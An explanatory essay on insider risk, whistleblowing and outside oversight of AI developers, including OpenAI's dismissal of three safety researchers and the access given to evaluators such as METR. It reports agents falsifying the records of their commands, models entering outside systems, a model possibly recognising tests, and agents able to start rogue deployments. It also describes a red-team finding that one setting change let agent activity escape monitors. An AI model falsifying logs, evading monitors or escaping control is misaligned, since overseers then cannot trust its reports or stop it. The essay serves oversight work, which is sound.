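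The table shows how these rules apply to people who learn that the head of research has suppressed the alert. Each person works in the place shown and reports to a public authority what they reasonably believe is a breach of AI law.

| Person reporting | California | European Union | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who triages alerts | Protected by SB 53 and general law | Protected | Protected |
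| Engineer with no safety duties | Protected by general law only | Protected | Protected |
| Freelance contractor | Generally unprotected | Protected | Protected |
| Employee of an outside vendor | Protected against the vendor only | Protected | Doubtful |

Freelancers and vendors' employees may see problems that safety staff miss. During the months without filters, for example, contractors on Anthropic's human feedback platforms might have noticed that the models answered questions they should have refused. OpenAI opened its hotline to contractors as well as employees, but a freelancer in California who used it would rely mainly on the company's promise not to end her contract.

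## When is an insider investigation a reprisal for raising concerns?

When a company dismisses an employee who has reported a danger, it may be retaliating against her for the report, or it may have caught her breaking a rule that it enforces against everyone. Sometimes both are true, because a manager who wants to be rid of a critic may welcome evidence that she broke a rule. Outsiders have struggled to tell which happened when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026.

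### From a safety proposal to a leak inquiry

The three had campaigned to keep AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should keep such checks possible. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times.

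In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Balesni circulated it inside OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

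Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's agreement. He argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

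METR published its findings in late August. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. The three researchers were also speaking out in September. Balesni wrote on 10 September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote the next day that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to an AFP report in The Standard.

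OpenAI's security investigators called in all three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news.

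### What each side says

OpenAI first said that three people, whom it did not name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told the broadcaster NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). In a longer statement on 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced in full, OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described, but did not explain what the breach was. It also said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

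The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that nobody gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They also say that each of them heard a different reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also describes this account.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
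|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | "Talking to METR was my job" | Signal was not approved, but was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening one sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |

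On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also wanted clear rules for those contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase). OpenAI replied that it agreed with the recommendations.

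METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It has since hired Greenblatt, who denies giving confidential information to reporters. On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

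The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The agreements cannot show whether employees now tell METR less than they used to.

### What outsiders can check

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation. OpenAI had appointed Korbak to work with METR, so the dispute about him is over how he did that work.

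Outsiders cannot tell whether anything confidential passed through the Signal chats. The automatic deletion may have destroyed evidence of a leak or messages that would have cleared the researchers. It is also not publicly known who decided to dismiss them or what the further breach of trust was.

It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If many colleagues also used them with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the use of Signal would look like a pretext. OpenAI's explanation would be much more convincing if it had dismissed people from its product teams for the same conduct. OpenAI probably has some of this information, because it interviewed other people during the leak inquiry.

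The timing is consistent with either account. The Information's article gave OpenAI a reason to look for a leaker in September, regardless of what the three had said in public. But the leak concerned the same danger they had been warning about, so a fair investigator would probably have wanted to question them, and a vindictive one would have started with them too.

Public criticism alone does not seem to explain why OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for slower development, and OpenAI is not publicly known to have dismissed any of its other employees who signed. Korbak and Balesni stood out more for their close contact with outside safety researchers. That contact could have been a genuine security problem, or it could have been what OpenAI's leaders wanted to stop.

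An honest mistake is a third possibility. Balesni wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### Two other departures from OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed a critic over an alleged leak before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had earlier taken his concerns about the company's security to board members. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he believes the alleged leak was a pretext for dismissing him.

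Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly which action he was fired for, so he could describe the document and argue that it was harmless. Korbak says nobody has told him which of his messages was wrong. If that is true, he cannot defend a particular message in the same way.

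The two cases are weak evidence of a policy of retaliation, despite their similarity. Most of the detail comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, and a company with real leaks would sometimes dismiss staff who had also criticised it.

David Robinson resigned at about the time of the October dismissals, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes at length, he argued that AI companies should run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He thought new rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture.

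Robinson's resignation is evidence about how OpenAI manages danger, but it does not help explain why the company dismissed the other three. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, responded by publicly calling the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct", which slightly supports the company's claim that staff can speak freely.

### Investigating the people who documented a failure

Korbak and Balesni had worked on an investigation that exposed serious failures by OpenAI. Weeks later, OpenAI investigated them. This was a form of self-review, whatever OpenAI found, because it was judging people who had helped document its mistakes. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because a finding that Korbak had behaved improperly with METR could make the resulting criticism seem less credible.

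OpenAI was already under pressure over how it had handled employees' warnings and an independent audit. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to the company on 9 September that new reporting and research suggested it "may have limited an independent audit" of the break-in. The House Democrats later cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress.

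None of this proves that the investigators were biased. They may have relied only on the evidence, and the security team may have had no connection with the failures in the report. But good faith is not enough under the accountants' test, which requires that an informed outsider would probably agree that they were unbiased. OpenAI has not given outsiders enough information to judge.

### OpenAI's case

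There are good reasons to take OpenAI's side seriously, because leaks do happen. The Information's article described a technique that rivals would want to copy, and within days of the dismissals the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan over the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. An employee who passes secrets to a well-meaning safety researcher still loses control of where they go next. Anthropic was also strict when it gave METR staff access similar to an employee's in October. It told its own staff to share information with them but excluded some categories, including model architectures, because of the high risk of a leak.

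OpenAI may also be unable to publish its evidence. To prove that someone leaked a design, it might have to describe the design. A detailed public accusation could also invade the person's privacy, lead to a lawsuit and help future leakers avoid detection. We would therefore expect silence from a careful employer with a strong case as well as from a company hiding a weak one.

Finally, a safety job cannot exempt someone from investigation. Safety researchers often have unusually wide access, so a company that never investigated them would be an easy target for a spy who joined the safety team. But in 2024 more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them have failed, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. Korbak, Balesni and Wang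 do not rely on that argument, because they say they leaked nothing. Their dispute with OpenAI is therefore mostly about facts, and someone with access to the evidence could settle much of it.

### How often would a flagged employee be innocent?

An investigation can accuse the wrong person even if nobody wants revenge. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are stealing or leaking secrets. Its detection software flags 90% of wrongdoers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five wrongdoers. It also flags 1% of the 4,995 innocent employees, or about 50 people. The chance that a flagged employee is guilty is

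4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 49.95) ≈ 8%,

or about one in twelve. The software is accurate about each individual, but innocent people outnumber guilty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false accusations.

A second check helps if it uses fresh evidence. Suppose investigators confirm 90% of the guilty people and wrongly confirm 10% of the innocent ones. They would confirm about four guilty people and five innocent ones, so more than half of the confirmed cases would still be wrong. For 80% of the confirmed cases to be correct, they could wrongly confirm only 2% of the innocent people. If they merely looked again at the signs that had triggered the software, they might confirm nearly everyone.

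Safety staff could be at greater risk of a false accusation even if no one intends it. For example, if 100 innocent employees regularly worked with outside evaluators, and this contact made the software ten times as likely to flag them, it would wrongly flag ten of them and about 49 other innocent staff. People who work with evaluators would be 2% of the workforce but about 17% of those falsely accused.

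A leak inquiry usually begins with a much smaller group. Suppose 100 people knew about Astra's technique and one of them leaked it. If 90% of leakers and 30% of innocent employees use disappearing messages, someone with such messages on their phone has only about a 3% chance of being the leaker. A sign that is rarer among innocent employees is stronger evidence. If only 3% of them had private chats with the suspected go-between, and 90% of leakers did, the chance would rise to about 23%. It would be lower if the company had suspected the wrong go-between, and Greenblatt denies the accusation.

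These figures are all assumptions, and OpenAI says it based its decision on more than Signal. Its investigators may have had strong evidence, such as a document that only one person had opened. But an alert or a suspicious habit alone is a reason to look further, and is rarely enough to dismiss anyone.

### Safeguards for the accused

Research on whistleblowers gives only a rough idea of how common retaliation is. In a 2010 study of large corporate frauds in America, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that 82% of the named employees who had exposed a fraud said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In a large survey of Australian public servants, published in 2008, about 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. The American figure covers people in famous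 scandals, while the Australian one includes many who reported ordinary problems internally. A safety researcher who embarrasses a leading AI company probably has more in common with the American group. But both figures rely on the employees' own accounts, and neither shows which safeguards work.

An outside investigator would do most to reduce OpenAI's conflict of interest. A lawyer answering to independent directors could read the full file, including the secrets, and publish only whether the evidence supported the stated reasons and whether other staff had been treated the same way. This would largely answer the objection that the evidence has to stay private. But the company would still choose and pay the lawyer, and witnesses might be afraid to talk. After OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, an outside inquiry concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's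 *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no way to give those investigators information confidentially.

Giving written reasons would be much less burdensome. Before a dismissal takes effect, the company could tell the employee in confidence which rule she broke, when, and what information was involved. She could then point out a mistake, for example by showing that a conversation had been authorised. The company would also find it harder to come up with a better reason later. It might have to leave out how it detected the breach, and cautious lawyers could make the document too vague to be useful. Still, the company could describe a secret to an employee who already knew it without exposing the secret to anyone new. Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns.

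Agreed rules for talking to evaluators could prevent some disputes. Anthropic's rule is useful because it lists forbidden subjects in advance. It would not have settled every question about Balesni's proposal, which concerned model architectures, because someone would still have had to decide whether a general argument against a type of design revealed anything about OpenAI's own designs. The rules should also specify which messaging apps staff may use. If the company runs the only approved channel, it can read what employees tell the evaluator about the company. The evaluator could hold the messages instead, and release them only for a specific investigation that someone independent had approved.

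OpenAI's new agreements only partly solve this problem. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but a request for confirmation might reveal which employee spoke to Apollo. Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

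An appeal is worth little if the people who made the decision also hear it. An independent director or an arbitrator could hear the case while the employee stayed on paid leave without access to company systems. That would protect the company's secrets as well as an immediate dismissal would, at the cost of a few weeks' pay. The company could also reinstate someone on leave more easily than someone it had publicly accused of breaking its trust.

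Searches of personal phones need stricter limits than searches of company computers. An employee can refuse to unlock her phone, but she may fear that refusing will look like guilt. The phone may hold messages to her doctor or lawyer, or a legally protected report to a regulator about the same employer. A complete ban on searching personal phones would give thieves an obvious place to hide evidence, but the company could ask an outside examiner to search only for messages with a named person between two dates, and to hand over only those relevant to the suspected leak. The examiner would withhold any report to a regulator, so the search would not reveal to the company that she had made one.

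## Can outsiders check the reviewers?

A company's own reviewers can catch a dishonest analyst, but they are poorly placed to catch an executive who controls all of them. An outside reviewer does not answer to that executive, but may see only what the company chooses to share, or may need its permission to publish.

AI developers face four main kinds of outside check. An outsider can review a company's report on its own risks, investigate after an incident, work inside the company as an evaluator, or carry out a legally required audit. Some laws also make companies report directly to regulators.

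These checks can uncover two kinds of failure. In the example of the copied weights, the company might have no rule to stop an analyst from closing an alert about an exception he approved himself. An outsider could discover that by reading the company's policies and asking a few questions. Or the company might have a good rule that the analyst broke once. To discover that, the outsider would need the alert, the closing note and the transcript, and some reason to pick that alert out of thousands.

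### Reviews of a company's own report

In early 2026 METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) first examined a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or otherwise act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy and other material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found weak reasoning in several places. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because they had missed some minor misbehaviour and the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

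The second review, which covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about models that automate research and development, was harsher. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a survey about people's use of the model had wrongly counted one missing answer as a negative one.

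The error was small and may have been innocent, but it resembles a wrongly closed alert because missing evidence was treated as an answer that suited the company. METR presumably found it by comparing the summary with the full answers. A reviewer told only that a company had closed 990 of 1,000 alerts as harmless could not make a similar comparison.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But payment is only one source of influence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's later assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

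Under arrangements set out in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, executives no longer decide alone whether an external review takes place. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also seek one. The Next Web calls this a power to demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, while thezvi calls it authority to request an external review. The difference between demanding and requesting would matter if executives objected. The trustees had not used the power for the August report, and thezvi thinks they should use it for the next one.

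The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they have less reason than its executives to avoid an awkward review. But they would still need a reason to ask for one. A risk report describes the company's risks as a whole, so it would mention a particular closed alert only if someone at Anthropic had already decided the alert mattered.

Anthropic also lets its staff read unredacted safety documents, including its safety roadmap. According to the public version of its 2025 pilot report, it made the redacted passages available to technical employees generally, as well as to METR. Employees know the company's systems and may spot a false claim that METR would miss. For example, an engineer who had seen a colleague dismiss a serious alert might recognise that a confident passage about monitoring was wrong. But unlike an outside reviewer, she would have to challenge her own employer.

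### One assessor, four developers

METR had more control over the questions in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

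The companies could not veto the public report, but they could decide which of their confidential information it included. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it removed some other supporting details without telling readers. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and one reader commented beneath the summary that evaluators need these relationships more than companies need to be evaluated.

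Any of the four companies could also have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined the study and left after METR found something serious, the published report would have covered only the other four, with no sign of the fifth. A reviewer faces the same difficulty when someone keeps an event out of the logs.

METR's method can expose a missing policy, because a company may admit that it does not monitor some kinds of work. It is much less likely to expose a wrongly closed alert. To find one, METR would need to check individual decisions instead of relying on the company's account of how its staff make them.

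### Inquiries after an incident

An investigator who arrives after an incident already knows roughly which events to examine, which makes a mishandled alert much easier to find. The terms of access still limit what she can discover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms under which METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI in July and August 2026.

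The investigators planned to spend two days in OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits. They could ask the company how it had assembled its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was too limited. But they could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This analysis alone cost about $400,000.

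The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found signs that agents had falsified the record of their commands and the results. The investigators had less independent evidence to check the transcripts against because they lacked direct access to the infrastructure data.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published findings, except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. That exception let METR tell readers what it had been unable to check. But the inquiry concerned the agents' behaviour and was not designed to establish whether executives had dismissed employees' warnings beforehand, as the *New York Times* later reported.

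METR also began investigating the incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. That investigation was still under way when Tom's Guide described it in early October 2026. Until METR reports, it is hard to say whether Anthropic has given it better access than OpenAI did.

This kind of inquiry begins only when someone knows that something has gone wrong, so it would miss an alert that an analyst had successfully buried.

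### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator can look for flaws before an incident occurs. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its monitoring of internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single software setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from another source, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. The employee also found that the monitors missed calls to subagents, helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic fixed that fault in less than a day.

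Someone who read only Anthropic's reports would probably not have found either fault. But both faults affected whether the system would raise an alert at all. METR's published account does not mention any test of what happened to alerts afterwards, including whether staff closed them correctly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators desks, company laptops and continuing access. Six days later the company chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but concedes that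 no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears not to meet the first condition. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work.

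In the terms of the accountants' code, this is a self-interest threat. A firm that sells services built around Claude has a reason to avoid finding that Claude is dangerous, even if nobody asks its evaluators to soften a report. Anthropic's best defence is probably that few organisations can do this work, and that a firm with many other clients risks less by displeasing one of them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the arrangement is not exclusive and Anthropic plans to add other evaluators. It has been talking to METR about joining at METR's own expense, and says that funding should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

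Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, also dispute METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Using several evaluators with different ties would reduce the effect of any one conflict of interest, as long as Anthropic does not give the most revealing work to the friendliest one.

### A design for embedded evaluation

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including access to live systems, staff and internal documents, so they could check one source against another. They could ask for more access, and the company would have to give a specific reason if it refused. They would stay permanently and look more closely at any serious incident. Other industries have precedents. The American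 nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present.

Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. These terms are stronger than METR's at OpenAI, which allowed OpenAI to redact almost anything not already public.

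Working beside the same people for years could make evaluators sympathetic to them. The proposal suggests rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. It also discusses a waiting period before an evaluator can take a job with the company she has assessed or with a competitor. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems.

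The evaluators would report their findings to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this employee may want to play down a difficult finding. A finding about that person should go straight to the board. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to report the worst cases to a government body, though they expect companies to resist this while the arrangement is voluntary.

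Of all the voluntary checks, this one is the most likely to reveal a wrongly closed alert. Evaluators would examine records such as alert queues, the filters that discard alerts, and logs of how staff handled earlier cases. However, the proposal mainly concerns alerts about AI agents. It leaves the protection of model weights for later work and does not include alerts about employees in its minimum scope.

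If a company gave an outside evaluator its closed alerts, staff directory and approval records, she could read every alert in which the reviewer had a conflict of interest. If these made up 2% of 12,000 closed alerts a year, she would have 240 to read. She would have to identify them herself from the directory and approval records, because a manager with something to hide might leave a case off a list the company supplied.

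### Confidential reports to regulators

Outsiders can also learn about insider risk without visiting the company, if it has to report figures to them. Delaney and colleagues propose indicators, grouped under means, motive and opportunity, that developers would report to regulators in a confidential annex.

| Heading | Examples of what the company would report | Likely effect of a wrongly closed alert |
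|---|---|---|
| Means | How much more its internal models help with weapons than public models do; whether they refuse harmful requests from authorised staff | None |
| Motive | Vetting for high-risk jobs; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how it reviews worrying behaviour; how many people it has flagged | Fewer breaches or flagged people |
| Opportunity | How many people can use, fine-tune or copy each model; how many can use versions with weaker filters; whether it logs all use; results of simulated insider attacks; past breaches | A breach missing from the list |

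A company would send a new report within 14 days if a change or a serious, unforeseen incident undermined its earlier argument that internal use was safe. Otherwise it would report every three months. It would have to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain why it had left out any type of evidence.

These indicators would quickly expose many missing policies. A regulator would notice if a company could not say how many people had access to its helpful-only models, or if it had never simulated an attack by an insider. The indicators are less useful for finding suppressed alerts. A team that closed alerts too readily would report a low number of flagged people, and Delaney and colleagues count a low number as evidence of safety when vetting and deterrence are also strong.

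To help separate the two explanations, the company could report how many alerts concerned its own monitoring and security staff, which department closed them, and how often a second reviewer reversed the decision. Suppose two companies each flag five employees in a quarter, but one has re-examined 200 closed alerts and reversed two decisions, while the other has re-examined none. The regulator would then have reason to question the second company first.

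The company would still produce the figures itself, and a regulator would need the staff and expertise to challenge them. Delaney and colleagues accept that reporting cannot replace technical safeguards and that its usefulness depends on the regulator's ability to assess it.

### Audits required by law, and a promise at the White House

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other laws. According to Charnock and colleagues, large developers must hire an independent outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the relevant section of the law. The same section requires these companies to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess both catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

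An auditor can easily check whether a company has published this description, so the audit should reveal whether a legally required policy is missing. Whether it would reveal a wrongly closed alert depends on how the auditor tests compliance. If a company's framework promised that two people would approve every closure, a thorough auditor could pick fifty closed alerts and look for the second approval. Without any promise about closures, the auditor might have no reason to look at the alerts. The company also hires the auditor, as it would for its accounts. A dishonest insider can fool outside auditors, as Leeson did at Barings.

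The European code of practice also requires independent outsiders, but they evaluate models. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon does not show what an analyst did with an alert.

In late September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed an accord at the White House, committing to independent external auditors. Tom's Guide points out that the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Journalists can at least ask each company who its auditor is and what the auditor has seen.

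Unlike METR, the Federal Trade Commission, which has opened an inquiry into AI companies, can demand documents and sworn answers. Those powers did not stop Joe Sullivan from hiding Uber's breach from the agency, but a jury convicted him for it. An employee who misled METR would probably risk only his job.

The four kinds of check differ most in who sets the questions and what happens if the company refuses to answer.

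| | Review of a company's report | Inquiry after an incident | Embedded evaluator | Legal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The report and selected internal material | Records of the incident and some staff | Close to an employee's | Evidence of compliance |
| Who chooses the questions | Mostly the company | Both sides, by agreement | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The law and the auditor |
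| Who pays | METR says it takes no company money | The same, for METR's part | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR would use its own funds | The company, in Illinois |
| Freedom to publish | Varies; Anthropic could edit one summary | OpenAI could redact most non-public details | Still unsettled at Anthropic | Depends on the law |
| Power to compel | None | None | Only what the contract gives | Legal duty to have the audit |
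| Could it reveal a wrongly closed alert? | Rarely | Yes, if it is linked to the incident | Yes, if closed alerts are in scope | Yes, if the auditor samples them |

### Do outsiders create a new leak risk?

An embedded evaluator has authorised access, so she is an insider too. Charnock and colleagues accept that she might overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to her work, and that employees may tell her things they have not told their managers. Confidential reports to regulators also carry a risk, because each one adds another description of the company's insider defences that must be protected.

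The danger is real, and involving outsiders has already gone wrong in a different way. According to Anthropic, the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems took place in environments that third parties ran. These incidents are mainly a reason not to send powerful models elsewhere for testing. An outsider who works in the company's offices on a company laptop does not need login details that can be stolen from another organisation's network, and the company can log what she opens and stop her from taking copies away.

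Knowledge is harder to contain than files. For this reason, some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator under a strict rule like this might be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an employee, who may be free to join one directly.

The size of the added risk depends on what the evaluators can see. Ten evaluators at a company with 5,000 employees would increase the number of insiders by only 0.2%. But if 100 employees knew a valuable training technique and all ten evaluators learned it, the number of people who could leak it would rise by 10%. Someone checking closed alerts seldom needs to know such a technique, so the company could usually withhold it without weakening the check. In their earlier paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest publishing only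 summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels.

A company can also use security rules to control an evaluator. If it can withhold any document as sensitive, it can withhold alerts that would embarrass it. Even if it trusts her completely, it might limit what it shows her for fear that a court in a lawsuit would order it to hand over her findings, as happened with an outside investigator's report on a data breach at Capital One.

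The company's own monitoring will eventually raise an alert about an evaluator. Its security staff would then be investigating someone whose job includes assessing their work. After OpenAI dismissed researchers who had worked with METR, an evaluator might reasonably worry about the staff's motives. The company should be able to suspend her access at once in case she is stealing something, but her organisation should be able to see the evidence, send a replacement and tell the public that the suspension took place.
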